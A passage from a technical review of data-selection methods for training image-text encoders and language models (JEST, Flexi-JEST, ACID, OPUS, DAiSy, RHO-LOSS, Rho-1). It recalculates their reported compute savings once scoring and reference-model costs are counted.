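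The formula also leaves out the computation for the matrix. At 80% filtering, the matrix has about 27 billion cells, and each cell needs a dot product of two 768-number vectors for each model, or about 8 × 10¹³ FLOPs in total. By the rule of two FLOPs per parameter per token, an image encoder with 86 million parameters that reads a picture as 256 patches needs about 4.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs per forward pass, or about 7 × 10¹⁵ for the whole super-batch. The matrix therefore adds only about 1%, although its size grows with the square of B and the chips have to exchange embeddings to fill it in.

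Storing the reference model's results is harder for joint selection than for independent selection. A method that scores pairs separately can save one number per pair, but JEST's losses depend on which other pairs land in the same super-batch, which isn't known in advance. Evans and colleagues propose saving the embeddings instead and recomputing the losses for each super-batch. If each image and each caption is stored as 768 32-bit numbers, a billion pairs would take up about 6 terabytes.

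A reference model can also be larger than the learner. If its forward pass takes compute R, scoring without stored embeddings takes F(2 + B/b) + R × B/b. Earlier work used small reference models, partly to save compute and partly for fear that small learners could not learn examples that are easy for a big model. *Active Data Curation Effectively Distills Large-Scale Multimodal Models* (Udandarao, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2024) uses the JEST sampling loop with a larger reference model to train small learners. It shows that selecting examples that are easy for the reference model is mathematically a form of distillation. Each example is weighted by the probability the larger model gives its true label, so the learner trains mostly on examples where the larger model agrees with the label.

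Google DeepMind adopted this variant for the two smallest models in its SigLIP 2 family. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) describe a final stage of 4 billion examples in which a 400-million-parameter model helps choose each batch of about 32,000 pairs. For one learner, which has 86 million parameters, they discard only half the candidates, to balance the gains against the compute. If FLOPs scale with parameters and the embeddings aren't already stored, even this filtering takes about 4.4 times as much compute per iteration as uniform sampling. For a learner that reads images in larger patches and needs less compute, they judged 75% filtering worth the extra compute.

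### Flexi-JEST

Flexi-JEST reduces the computation needed to score candidates by using a coarser version of the learner. Its image encoder is a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into square patches and treats each as a token. A 256-by-256-pixel image gives 256 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, but only 64 patches of 32 by 32. Evans and colleagues estimate that using the larger patches, and so fewer tokens, cuts the FLOPs of a forward pass by 72% and its running time by 67%. They leave the text encoder unchanged because the image encoder accounts for most of the computation.

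The same parameters have to work at both patch sizes. *FlexiViT* (Beyer, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) showed how to do this by varying the patch size at random during training and resizing the layer that reads the patches, while all other weights stay the same. Flexi-JEST simplifies the recipe by encoding half of each chosen batch with small patches and half with large ones. It then pools the embeddings, so every image is still compared with every caption in the loss. Without training on large patches, the low-resolution scores were poor, and Flexi-JEST did worse than uniform sampling. Evans and colleagues also tried dropping three quarters of the patches instead of enlarging them. When the model had not been trained on the low-resolution version, dropping patches gave better scores than enlarging them, but training on both versions helped less.

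Training on the large patches is itself a saving. If A is the cost of a low-resolution pass as a fraction of a full one, the cost per kept pair is

3F × (0.5 + 0.5A) + A × F × B/b

Total compute is the sum of training, with half the examples at each resolution, and scoring. The learner can no longer reuse the scoring pass for training because that pass used low-resolution images. A low-resolution image has a quarter of the patches, which suggests that A, the compute it needs relative to a full-resolution image, is 0.25. At 80% filtering, this gives a total of 1.04 times the compute of uniform sampling. Evans and colleagues use a more conservative A of 0.28, which gives 1.10 times.

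That 10% overhead again assumes stored reference embeddings. The table extends the formula to other filtering levels and adds the case where a reference model of the same size scores every candidate from scratch at full resolution.

| Share discarded | Flexi-JEST, stored embeddings | Flexi-JEST, fresh reference scores |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 4.9 |

With stored embeddings and 50% filtering, an iteration of joint example selection uses less compute than one of uniform sampling at full resolution. This comparison understates the overhead of selection, because a developer could train on mixed resolutions without selecting examples and use only 64% as much compute. At 80% filtering, the overhead is about 73% over mixed-resolution training, compared with 10% over full-resolution training.

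### What a language model would need

The sigmoid loss suits JEST partly because each cell of the matrix depends only on one image and one caption. The program can compute the matrix once and then score any batch by adding up cells. In CLIP's softmax loss, each term is divided by a sum over the batch, which changes whenever the batch grows. Evans and colleagues wrote a softmax version of JEST that recomputes this sum at every chunk. The softmax version speeds up training by a similar amount but is less efficient to run, especially when the batch is spread over many chips.

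A language model's loss has no cross terms. *OPUS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) defines the loss of a text as an average over its own tokens, so the other texts in the batch don't affect it. If JEST were applied to a language model, every off-diagonal cell of the matrix would be zero, and JEST would reduce to sampling texts by their individual scores.

Texts still affect one another through the update they jointly produce. Two copies of the same article push the parameters in the same direction, so the second adds less than the first. OPUS measures this with gradients. It scores a candidate z, given the texts already chosen, as

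score(z) = η × ⟨u_z, g⟩ − η² × ⟨u_z, G⟩

Here η is the step size, u_z is the direction in which z alone would move the parameters, g is the gradient of the loss on a small set of target texts, and G is the sum of the directions of the texts already chosen. The angle brackets denote a dot product. The first term rewards a text that would reduce the loss on the target set, and the second penalises it for repeating what is already in the batch. Suppose η is 1, two copies of an article each score 1.0 on the first term, and ⟨u_z, u_z⟩ is 0.8. Once one copy is in the batch, the other's score falls to 0.2, below that of an unrelated text scoring 0.6.

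OPUS then samples texts one at a time in proportion to the exponential of their scores and updates G after each choice, much as JEST does with its chunks. Similar texts lower each other's scores in OPUS, whereas the heron and the stork raise each other's scores in JEST because each supplies a hard wrong answer for the other. The OPUS formula also simplifies the effect of curvature, meaning how the gradient changes as the parameters move. *Minibatch Selection for Language Models via Partition Matroid Constrained Gradient Matching* (2026) describes an earlier method, GREATS, that likewise approximates how much each added text would reduce the loss on a validation set.

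Gradients are much larger than embeddings. In *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) build a matrix of the dot products between texts' gradients, the closest counterpart to JEST's matrix. They train only a small set of parameters added to an 8-billion-parameter model, but each gradient still has 21 million entries, about 27,000 times as many as a JEST embedding. They choose 64 texts from 128 candidates, while JEST chooses 32,768 pairs from 163,840. OPUS avoids storing full gradients by compressing them into short summaries. It also scores only 512 tokens of each text, although the training texts were 6,144 tokens long in its runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

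JEST starts with the diagonal, because a pair's own learnability is a useful score. Chen and colleagues remove the diagonal when they estimate how well a text agrees with the rest of the batch, because a gradient's dot product with itself includes its own random noise. Keeping the diagonal would favour the noisiest texts, which often have wrong labels.

Predicting the interactions takes less compute than calculating them at every step. *Group-Level Data Selection for Efficient Pretraining* (2025) measures the joint effect of some groups of texts on a reference loss and trains a small model to predict it for other pairs. The predicted effect is the sum of the two texts' influences, weighted by how the texts are related.

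Text-only models can also use a contrastive loss, and the original idea applies to them more directly. *Breaking the Batch Barrier (B3) of Contrastive Learning via Smart Batch Mining* (2025) trains text-embedding models, which turn passages into embeddings for search. The method uses a teacher model's rankings to link examples that would be hard negatives for one another, groups the linked examples into clusters, and fills each batch with several random clusters.

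## Experiments with joint example selection: gains and full costs

Evans and colleagues tested JEST at two scales. In runs of 3 billion examples, they compared it with uniform sampling under otherwise equal conditions. They also compared it with SigLIP, the model Zhai and colleagues introduced with the sigmoid loss. The standard version of SigLIP trained on 40 billion uniformly sampled examples. The 13-fold and tenfold gains come from the comparison with SigLIP. The compute totals behind these gains exclude the reference model, and including it cuts the saving to between two- and fourfold for a developer who trains only one model.

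### Models, data and benchmarks

The main learner combines a ViT-B/16 image encoder, which splits each image into 16-pixel patches, with BERT-B, a text encoder of similar design. It trains on batches of 32,768 image-text pairs, spread over 256 Google TPU chips. At that batch size, 4 billion examples take about 122,000 iterations and 40 billion take about 1.2 million.

The training data come from WebLI, a Google dataset that, according to Tschannen and colleagues, has 10 billion images and 12 billion alt-texts (the short descriptions that web pages attach to pictures) in 109 languages. The JEST learners draw their examples from a billion-scale English subset, already loosely filtered to remove captions that clearly don't fit their images.

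The reference models learn from much smaller and cleaner sets. WebLI-curated holds about 100 million pairs that passed strict filters for text quality, image quality and how well the two match. WebLI-curated++ adds about 600 million pairs. Too few web captions met the matching standard, so Evans and colleagues replaced those that failed with captions written by models from Google's PaLI family. JEST and Flexi-JEST use reference models trained on the first set, and JEST++ and Flexi-JEST++ use reference models trained on the second.

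The results are measured with four scores. In zero-shot classification on ImageNet, the model gives each photograph the label whose text embedding is closest to the image embedding, without any training on the labels. Ten-shot classification gives it ten labelled examples of each class. The other two scores use COCO, a set of captioned photographs, and measure how often the model ranks the right caption first for a picture, or the right picture first for a caption. A wider average also includes four image datasets covering birds, cars, pets and everyday objects.

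### Gains in runs of three billion examples

The target was the average score of a run on 3 billion uniformly sampled examples. JEST reached that score after 2 billion examples when it discarded 50% of the candidates, after 1 billion at 80%, and after 0.67 billion at 90%. These are reductions in iterations, so the break-even rule applies. Dividing each reduction factor by the relative compute per iteration gives the net savings below, which are calculated from the published formulas and not reported in the paper.

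| Share discarded | Examples to match the baseline | Reduction in iterations | Net saving, stored reference embeddings | Net saving, fresh reference scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 billion | 1.5× | 1.1× | 0.75× |
| 80% | 1 billion | 3× | 1.3× | 0.75× |
| 90% | 0.67 billion | 4.5× | 1.1× | 0.6× |

At this scale, full-resolution JEST saves many iterations but very little compute. If the reference model has to score every candidate from scratch, JEST adds more compute than it saves at all three settings. The reductions may be somewhat too low, because they appear to come from points partway through 3-billion-example runs, when the learning rate (the size of each update) was still high. A run planned to stop at 1 billion examples would probably score better at that point.

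The benefit of joint selection at this scale was mostly better quality. Over the full 3 billion examples, discarding 90% of candidates improved the average score by up to 6%. Scores rose steadily with stricter filtering under joint selection, but not when pairs were selected one at a time with the same learnability score. With the easy-reference rule, one-at-a-time selection made results worse at high filtering levels, while joint selection still improved them.

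The gains also depended on a change to the optimiser. With the default settings of Adam, the standard procedure for turning gradients into updates, training became unstable and discarding 80% did no better than discarding 50%. The fix was to make Adam average gradient sizes over a shorter period, which had also worked for Zhai and colleagues when they met the same instability with very large batches. Evans and colleagues infer that a selected batch behaves like a larger random one. As evidence, they kept the pool at about 160,000 candidates and halved the training batch to about 16,000 pairs, with no noticeable loss in performance. Halving the batch would reduce compute per iteration by only about 14%, however, because scoring the pool takes most of it.

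### Which run gives 13 times and which gives 10

The tenfold reduction in compute and the 13-fold reduction in iterations come from different variants. JEST++ at full resolution needed 13 times fewer iterations, matching SigLIP's average over eight benchmarks after roughly 3 billion examples (40 billion divided by 13). Each iteration takes 2.33 times the usual compute, so by the published accounting that run uses about 5.6 times less compute overall. Flexi-JEST++ needed about 11 times fewer iterations, each using 1.10 times the usual compute, which gives the tenfold reduction.

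The detailed scores are for slightly longer runs. The compute column gives the published figures, relative to SigLIP.

| Model | Examples | Compute | ImageNet ten-shot | ImageNet zero-shot | COCO, image to text | COCO, text to image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 40 billion | 100% | 70.3 | 76.7 | 65.2 | 47.4 |
| JEST | 5 billion | 29% | 68.2 | 75.5 | 66.1 | 47.9 |
| JEST++ | 4 billion | 23% | 70.3 | 76.9 | 70.3 | 53.3 |
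| Flexi-JEST++ | 4 billion | 11% | 68.2 | 75.8 | 68.0 | 51.2 |
| Flexi-JEST++ | 10 billion | 28% | 71.1 | 77.2 | 70.2 | 53.3 |

JEST++ did about as well as SigLIP on ImageNet and five to six points better on COCO. Flexi-JEST++ at 4 billion examples was worse on both ImageNet scores and matched SigLIP's average only because of its COCO gains. A developer who cares about classification would need a longer run. The 10-billion-example version beat SigLIP on all four scores, but it used 28% of SigLIP's compute, more than JEST++ needed to match or beat SigLIP on all four.

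Low resolution explains part of Flexi-JEST's advantage. At equal FLOPs, uniform sampling also improved when Evans and colleagues trained on more low-resolution images. Flexi-JEST still beat uniform sampling at mixed resolution, provided at least a quarter of its training data was low-resolution. But SigLIP trained entirely at full resolution, so the ninefold and tenfold figures combine the gain from selection with a saving that uniform sampling could also have achieved. Flexi-JEST's time saving is slightly smaller than its FLOP saving, because each iteration takes about 1.2 times as long as a uniform one but uses only 1.10 times the FLOPs.

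JEST's saving in iterations was much larger against the 40-billion-example baseline than against the 3-billion one. Plain JEST with 80% filtering needed a third as many examples to match the 3-billion baseline, and an eighth as many to come within half a point of the 40-billion one. Uniform sampling improved slowly between 4 billion and 40 billion examples, from 73.6 to 76.7 on zero-shot ImageNet and from 52.5 to 56.3 on the COCO average. At that stage, it needs many times more compute to match even a modest improvement in quality. A developer who would otherwise train on 3 billion examples therefore shouldn't expect a tenfold saving from JEST.

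The method also worked on a larger encoder, ViT-L. JEST++, trained on 4 billion examples with 23% of the published compute, matched the zero-shot ImageNet score of SigLIP trained on 40 billion examples. It scored 1.6 and 3.6 points higher on the COCO measures and 1.6 points lower on ten-shot ImageNet. The paper reports an average improvement of 1.8 points, but the four listed scores improve by an average of 0.9.

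### How much depends on the reference data

Evans and colleagues varied the reference data while the learner trained on full WebLI. A reference model trained on a weakly filtered, billion-scale set improved the learner by 0.3% over uniform sampling. Two moderately filtered sets of about 300 million pairs gave gains of about 1.5%, and the strictly filtered set of 100 million pairs gave 2.7%. The smaller sets produced weaker reference models, but these selected better batches.

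When the researchers trained the reference model for longer on WebLI-curated alone, both it and the learner improved, but only up to about 1 billion examples, or ten passes over the set. By then the reference model had learned what it could from the data. The 600 million additional pairs in WebLI-curated++ removed this limit, so the improvement from JEST to JEST++ required another large round of data preparation.

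The reference model also affects which tasks the learner does well. The WebLI-curated++ reference scored 74.2 and 56.8 on the two COCO tasks, better than both SigLIP and JEST++, but only 67.1 on zero-shot ImageNet and 64.1 on cars, where SigLIP scored 92.0. Training on the selected parts of WebLI removed most of these weaknesses. JEST++ averaged 78.2 over the eight benchmarks, against 76.4 for SigLIP and 70.2 for the reference. But its largest gains were on COCO, where the reference was strongest, and it scored 2.5 points below SigLIP on cars, where the reference was weakest. Some of the measured efficiency therefore comes from training the learner on certain kinds of data, and a developer with different goals would need a different reference set.

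A good reference model makes filtering the main dataset unnecessary. Over 4 billion training examples, removing WebLI's loose filter lowered zero-shot ImageNet accuracy by 4.2 points with uniform sampling but only 0.2 points with JEST++, which lost nothing on COCO.

To test the method on public data, Evans and colleagues trained a smaller-budget model on LAION-2B, an open collection of about 2 billion image-text pairs from the web, after removing unsafe material. The model used coarser 32-pixel patches to match earlier work.

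| Method | Examples | ImageNet zero-shot | COCO average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling (SigLIP) | 1.3 billion | 57.2 | 43.3 |
| DBP, which prunes the dataset in advance | 5.3 billion | 65.5 | 48.4 |
| JEST++ | 1.3 billion | 66.8 | 54.8 |

JEST++ beat DBP, the best earlier method, with a quarter of the examples, but its compute advantage is smaller. With stored reference embeddings, its 1.3 billion examples take as much compute as about 3 billion uniformly sampled ones. If a reference model of the learner's size scores every candidate afresh, they take as much as 5.2 billion would, almost exactly the number DBP used. Pruning data in advance also takes compute that the example counts leave out. The reference model was trained on Google's private data, so an outside group couldn't repeat this test from public material alone.

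### Adding the missing costs

The published compute figures for JEST++ cover only the learner. They exclude the FLOPs used to train the reference model and compute its embeddings, which Evans and colleagues assume are already on disk. They also exclude the filtering and recaptioning of the reference data. The paper lists 5 billion training examples for the reference model trained on WebLI-curated++, more than the 4 billion that the learner saw.

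The recount below is an independent calculation, not a result from the paper. It measures compute in forward passes of the learner on one pair. It assumes that the reference model is the same size as the learner and processes every candidate at full resolution, that a training step takes as much compute as three forward passes, and that JEST reuses its scoring pass for training. It ignores the small amount of arithmetic needed to compare embeddings.

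Training SigLIP on 40 billion examples takes 120 billion passes. JEST++ trains on 4 billion examples at 7 passes each, or 28 billion passes, which is the published 23% of SigLIP's total. Because it discards 80% of candidates, it has to examine 20 billion examples to select those 4 billion. Scoring the candidates with the reference model adds 20 billion passes, bringing the total to 48 billion, or 40% of SigLIP's. Training the reference model on 5 billion examples adds another 15 billion, for a total of 63 billion, or 52.5%. Including both steps reduces the saving from 4.3 times to 1.9 times.

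Flexi-JEST++ uses 13.3 billion passes to train the learner. Scoring by the reference model adds the same 20 billion, which is more than the learner itself uses, and training the reference model adds another 15 billion. The total is 48.3 billion passes, or 40% of the baseline, so the full reduction is 2.5-fold rather than the ninefold reduction for the learner alone.

Scoring every candidate afresh is the worst case, however. The 20 billion candidates come from a billion-scale pool, so the same pairs come up many times. If the pool holds 1 billion pairs, the developer can run the reference model over it once and store the embeddings, which takes 1 billion passes instead of 20 billion.

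| Costs counted, as a share of SigLIP's compute | JEST++ | Flexi-JEST++ |
|---|---|---|
| Learner only (published) | 23% (saves 4.3×) | 11% (9.0×) |
| Learner and fresh reference scoring | 40% (2.5×) | 28% (3.6×) |
| Learner, fresh scoring and reference training | 52.5% (1.9×) | 40% (2.5×) |
| Learner, stored embeddings and reference training | 37% (2.7×) | 24% (4.1×) |
| The same, with the reference costs shared by ten runs | 25% (4.1×) | 12% (8.1×) |

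Including fresh scoring and reference training also shrinks the savings in the headline runs. The run with 13 times fewer iterations uses about 2.3 times less compute instead of 5.6 times less. The run that used ten times less compute before these additions uses about 2.7 times less.

The biggest uncertainty is how long the reference model trained. Evans and colleagues also describe WebLI-curated++ reference models trained on 1 billion and 2 billion examples. If the 2-billion-example model could produce the same learner, the full cost with fresh scoring would be 45% for JEST++ and 33% for Flexi-JEST++.

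The compute used to prepare the reference data is harder to estimate, because the paper gives no FLOPs for it. Running a filtering model as large as the learner over a billion pairs adds about 0.8% of the baseline's compute each time. Recaptioning could add more. If the captioning model needed 20 times the compute of the learner's forward pass for each picture, a figure made up for illustration, rewriting 600 million captions would add 10%. In JEST's favour, the uniform baseline depends on its own filter, which JEST++ can do without. The compute for that filter is also missing from the 40-billion-example figure.

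The extra compute doesn't grow with the number of learners, so reuse spreads it across runs. Once the reference model is trained and its embeddings are stored, a second run on the same pool needs compute only for its own training. After ten runs, the saving is close to the published figure. A laboratory that trains many versions of a model to compare settings could plausibly do that many runs. It would need to keep the reference model, the pool and the image preparation the same across them, however, and Evans and colleagues trained a separate ViT-L reference for their ViT-L learner.

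Total compute also depends on run length. Training the reference model takes a fixed amount of compute, so its share falls as the learner trains for longer, but the compute for fresh scoring grows in proportion to the run. At 10 billion examples, JEST++ with fresh scoring and reference training would use 112% of SigLIP's compute. It scored four points higher on average, so the extra compute would produce a better model. With stored embeddings for a pool of 1 billion pairs, the same run would use 72%.

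### Follow-up work and adoption

Udandarao and colleagues, a group that included three of the four JEST researchers, rebuilt the method on public training data. They trained small encoders on 3 billion examples from DataComp-1B, an open image-and-text dataset, and compared several ways of choosing batches:

| Method | Average over 27 tests |
|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 60.1 |
| Learnability score, one pair at a time | 62.6 |
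| JEST | 64.4 |
| ACID, the group's own variant | 65.8 |

The 27 tests make this comparison more reliable than one based on four or eight scores. When the group repeated the training runs with different random starting values, the standard deviation of scores on single tests ranged from 0.15 to 12.5 points. They dropped the most variable tests until the standard deviation of the average was below 0.15 points. JEST's 4.3-point lead over uniform sampling is far larger than that. The learner was trained on public data, but the reference model was again trained on WebLI-curated++.

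ACID (active curation as implicit distillation) is the variant that uses a reference model larger than the learner. Udandarao and colleagues found that larger learners did best with larger references, and that even a tiny reference beat uniform sampling. A small reference would reduce the compute counted in the recount, but the gain would also be smaller.

ACID on 3 billion examples also outperformed ordinary distillation on 13 billion. Counting the learner alone, it used about 1.9 times less compute. The group's compute figures leave out the larger model for both methods, but the omitted compute is nearly equal here. If neither method stores results, ACID at 80% filtering needs 15 billion passes of its reference model, and distillation needs 13 billion passes of its teacher. But ACID did worse than distillation on four of the 27 tests, including cars and textures, possibly because selection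 discarded useful data. JEST++ also did worse than SigLIP on cars.

For SigLIP 2, which Google DeepMind released in February 2025, Tschannen and colleagues still trained every model on 40 billion examples and used active selection only in an extra stage for the two smallest. Before that stage, they fine-tuned the 400-million-parameter teacher on 1 billion examples of JEST's high-quality curated data, so that it combined broad knowledge with the ability to identify good pairs.

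As an extra training stage, selection adds compute. At an estimated 4.4 times the usual compute per iteration, the stage for the 86-million-parameter model uses as much compute as training on about 18 billion uniformly sampled examples, or 44% of the compute for 40 billion examples with the plain sigmoid loss. Fine-tuning the teacher adds another 12%, but the two small models can share that teacher. Tschannen and colleagues credit the stage for the small model's large gains, though the evidence is indirect because other parts of the recipe also changed. In one comparison that supports their view, the small model that went through the stage beat a flexible-resolution version that hadn't, mainly on natural photographs. At 400 million parameters, where neither version went through the stage, the two performed about equally.

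No outside laboratory was known to have replicated the JEST results by December 2026. In the closest independent work, *Differential-informed Sample Selection Accelerates Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) remove the reference model, arguing that training one can take too much compute. Their method, DISSect, compares the model being trained with an earlier version of itself. Networks tend to learn correctly matched pairs first and memorise mismatched ones later, so a pair is suspect if the model's similarity score for its image and caption has risen a lot since early training. DISSect prefers pairs whose score has fallen.

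On CC3M, a set of about 3 million captioned images, DISSect trained on 30% of the pairs in each batch, and the resulting model found the right COCO image for a caption 21.3% of the time. Training on every pair gave 21.4%, and training on a random 30% gave 19.4%. Zhao and colleagues describe this as 70% fewer iterations, but the learner still runs its forward pass on every pair, so compute falls by about 47%. The saving is smaller once the early epochs, in which DISSect trains on all the data, are counted. They didn't compare DISSect with JEST, and their largest dataset has 15 million pairs, so the results don't show how the two methods would compare on billions of pairs.

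All of these experiments trained encoders that match images with text, not chatbots. Such encoders can process images for a chatbot. Tschannen and colleagues, for example, attached SigLIP 2 to a language model with 2 billion parameters and kept the encoder fixed while training the rest of the system. The language model is the larger part of such a system, and its loss lacks the cross terms between examples that JEST uses.

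## Experiments that test other selection methods at equal cost

JEST's batch-level scores depend on the contrastive loss, but scoring examples one at a time works for almost any model. Researchers have tried it on image classifiers, image-text encoders and language models. The main savings they report are mostly in iterations or tokens, and many of these shrink or become net increases in compute once scoring is included.

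### Classifiers and the size of the scoring model

Mindermann and colleagues call their version of the learnability score RHO-LOSS, short for reducible holdout loss. Their largest test used Clothing-1M, about a million web photographs of clothes in 14 categories, many with wrong labels. At each step, the program drew ten times as many photographs as it needed and trained on the top-scoring tenth. Averaged over five network designs, RHO-LOSS matched uniform sampling in one-eighteenth as many iterations. It reduced FLOPs 2.7-fold, counting those used to train the reference model.

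The 18-fold figure depends on the accuracy target. With ResNet-50, one of the five designs, uniform sampling took 2 epochs to reach 60% accuracy and RHO-LOSS took 1. To reach 69%, uniform sampling took 30 epochs and RHO-LOSS took 2. Uniform sampling never got past 70%, so at 69% it had almost stopped improving, much like the 40-billion-example baseline in the JEST experiments. Mindermann and colleagues also used default optimiser settings throughout to show that their method needs no tuning, which left the uniform baseline untuned.

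In *Bad Students Make Great Teachers*, Evans and colleagues tested RHO-LOSS on JFT-300M, a Google collection of photographs in which about a fifth of the labels are wrong. When RHO-LOSS discarded half the candidate images and used a tiny reference model, it saved no training iterations and used 79% more compute than uniform sampling. Nearly all of the extra compute came from running the learner (the model being trained) over the candidates.

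Their remedy was to leave the learner out of the scoring. A small stand-in model trains alongside the learner on the same batches, and the score is the stand-in's loss minus the loss of an equally small reference model. If β is the fraction of iterations still needed and r is the compute of the small model relative to the learner, then

compute relative to uniform sampling = β × (1 + 7r/3) + r

The term 7r/3 covers two small models scoring two candidates each (4r/3) and the training of the stand-in (r). The final r is the compute for training the reference model, over a run as long as the baseline. If the scoring models are as large as the learner, r is 1 and training the reference model alone takes as much compute as the baseline, so the method can't save compute unless someone has already trained the reference model or several runs share it.

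The formula reproduces the published results for image-text encoders trained on ALIGN, a noisy web collection of over a billion pairs. Scoring models as large as the learner cut iterations by 51% but used 2.6 times the compute of uniform sampling. Tiny scoring models cut iterations by 43% and compute by 26%. The headline figures of 51% fewer updates and up to 25% less computation therefore come from different configurations. On JFT-300M, a smaller learner saved 18% of iterations and 3% of compute, but the published formula for that task leaves out the compute used to train the stand-in model. With that training included, the method used about 3% more compute than uniform sampling.

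### Choosing tokens within a text

*Rho-1* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) applied the learnability score to individual tokens. As a 1.1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical web pages, its loss fell noticeably on only 26% of tokens. The loss was already low on another 51%, stayed high on 11%, and rose on 12%. The method feeds the whole text through the model, because the model needs earlier tokens as context to predict later ones, but includes only the 60–70% of tokens with the highest learnability in the loss.

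The experiments continued training two existing models on 15 billion tokens from OpenWebMath, a set of mathematical web pages. Compared with ordinary training on the same pages, selection raised the average score on nine tests from 21.6% to 38.1% for the 1.1-billion-parameter model and from 55.8% to 66.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Selection matched ordinary training's accuracy 5 to 10 times faster.

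Dropping a token from the loss saves almost no compute, since the model still has to process it. Scoring tokens adds about a third of the compute of a training step, because the reference model is as large as the learner. The reference model also trained for three epochs on half a billion tokens. With this extra compute included, matching the 15-billion-token baseline takes as much compute as ordinary training on roughly 3.5 to 5.5 billion tokens, about 2.7 to 4.3 times less than the baseline.

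However, the reference data was a mixture of maths text written by GPT models and curated material, and the baseline had no access to it. Lin and colleagues also trained a reference model on OpenWebMath alone, using slightly different scoring rules. On the six tests common to both experiments, the 1.1-billion-parameter model gained 22.6 points with the original reference data and at most 3.3 with OpenWebMath alone. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the original reference data, half a billion tokens of good text whose content influenced the model through selection.

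### Language models trained from scratch

OPUS, which scores texts by their gradients, has a reported overhead of 4.7%. Wang and colleagues say it cut computation eightfold compared with random selection when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on web text. They compared runs that used the same number of tokens for updates and treated scoring as a separate overhead. When OPUS scores 512 tokens per candidate and discards half the candidates, it scores 1,024 tokens for every sequence it trains on. That is 4% of the training tokens when sequences are 24,576 tokens long, as in the runs with a smaller model, but 17% at 6,144 tokens and 50% at 2,048.

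In *DAiSy*, Fan and Jaggi (2026) reran OPUS on sequences of 2,048 tokens. Each step took 4.4 times as long as a step with uniform sampling, or 7.3 times as long when OPUS chose whole documents. Their implementation may be slower than the original, but the overhead depends on both sequence length and the method.

DAiSy, the paper's own method, scores candidates without running the learner on them. Before training, a separate network turns each document into a list of 768 numbers. During training, the learner's ordinary backward pass also gives, with little extra arithmetic, a measure of how much each document in the batch would lower the loss on a set of target texts. A linear formula, refitted every ten steps, predicts a document's rank on this measure from its 768 numbers. Scoring a new candidate takes a single dot product, and the total overhead is about 5.6% of training FLOPs.

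Fan and Jaggi trained models of 124 million and 720 million parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text, with questions and answers from five reasoning benchmarks as the target. When DAiSy picked the best quarter of the candidates, it matched uniform sampling's final loss on held-out benchmark questions with 7.6 times fewer tokens for the small model and 4.7 times fewer for the large one. The small model's baseline was slow, since 33.6 billion tokens is about 15 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount for its size.

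The 5.6% figure excludes the compute used to produce the 768-number embeddings. The network that produces them is about as big as the small learner, so embedding a document takes about a fifth as much compute as training that learner on it. If every candidate needs a new embedding, the compute saving is about fourfold at both sizes, rather than 7.2-fold and 4.5-fold. A developer who trains several models on the same corpus can reuse the embeddings and get closer to the higher figures.

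The table collects these results. The compute figures for Rho-1 and DAiSy are calculations from published settings, not measurements.

| Method | Task | Baseline | Reduction in iterations or tokens | Reduction in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RHO-LOSS | Classifying clothes | Uniform sampling | 18× | 2.7× |
| RHO-LOSS, rerun on JFT-300M | Classifying photographs | Uniform sampling | None | None (79% more) |
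| Tiny scoring models | Image-text encoder | Uniform sampling | 1.8× | 1.4× |
| Rho-1 | Continued training on maths | Training on every token | 5–10× | 2.7–4.3× |
| OPUS | 1.5-billion-parameter language model | Random selection | 8× | Depends on sequence length |
| DAiSy | 124-million-parameter language model | Uniform sampling | 7.6× | 4–7× |
| DAiSy | 720-million-parameter language model | Uniform sampling | 4.7× | 4–4.5× |

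DAiSy improved benchmark results but made predictions of ordinary web text worse. With the strictest selection, which kept one candidate in 64, the small model's loss on general web pages rose from 2.89 under uniform sampling to 3.28. That increase is larger than the gap between the small model and the model six times its size, which had a loss of 2.59 under uniform sampling.

Filtering the text beforehand also gave much of the benefit. Fan and Jaggi trained one baseline by uniform sampling from FineWeb-Edu, web text that a classifier had already rated as educational. They also ran DAiSy on the unfiltered pool, with high-rated FineWeb-Edu documents as its target. At 720 million parameters, average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 49.0% for uniform sampling from the unfiltered pool, 52.2% for the filtered baseline and 53.1% for the best DAiSy run. The filter alone therefore gave about three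 of the four points that DAiSy gained.

### How a mismatched schedule creates a speed-up

The learning rate usually starts high and falls to nearly zero by the planned end of a run. While it is high, the parameters keep overshooting good values, so much of the fall in loss comes late. A model halfway through a long run therefore looks worse than one that has finished a run half as long. This can make a useless method look fast, as in an invented example:

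1. A researcher plans a baseline run of 100,000 iterations, with the learning rate reaching zero at the last one.
2. The researcher plans a run of 50,000 iterations with the new method, with the learning rate reaching zero there.
3. At iteration 50,000, the new method has finished with a loss of 2.20. The baseline is at 2.35, and its learning rate is still half the peak.
4. The baseline takes until iteration 90,000 to get down to 2.20, so the researcher reports a 1.8-fold speed-up.
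5. Someone reruns the baseline with a schedule of 50,000 iterations, and it also finishes at 2.20. The method saved nothing.

Kaddour and colleagues found this kind of error in several papers on efficient training. Typically, both runs had the same number of iterations, but the new method's iterations took less time. The papers then compared the two runs when the faster one finished, while the baseline's learning rate was still high.

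"No Train No Gain" gives every method the same number of hours on a reference machine, ties the learning rate to elapsed time, and tunes each method's settings. Its data-selection tests train a 120-million-parameter BERT-style model, which fills in missing words, on C4, a large collection of web pages. They compare standard training with selective backprop, which trains on the examples with the highest loss, and RHO-LOSS, which uses a reference model to help choose examples. Scoring time counts toward the hours for both selection methods, but the time needed to train RHO-LOSS's reference model does not. A second experiment also leaves out scoring time and gives all three methods the same number of iterations.

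| Method | Loss after 24 hours | GLUE after 24 hours | Loss with free selection (12 hours) | GLUE with free selection (12 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 2.10 | 78.3 | 2.21 | 77.8 |
| Selective backprop | 2.18 | 77.9 | 2.23 | 77.9 |
| RHO-LOSS | 2.16 | 77.8 | 2.19 | 77.2 |

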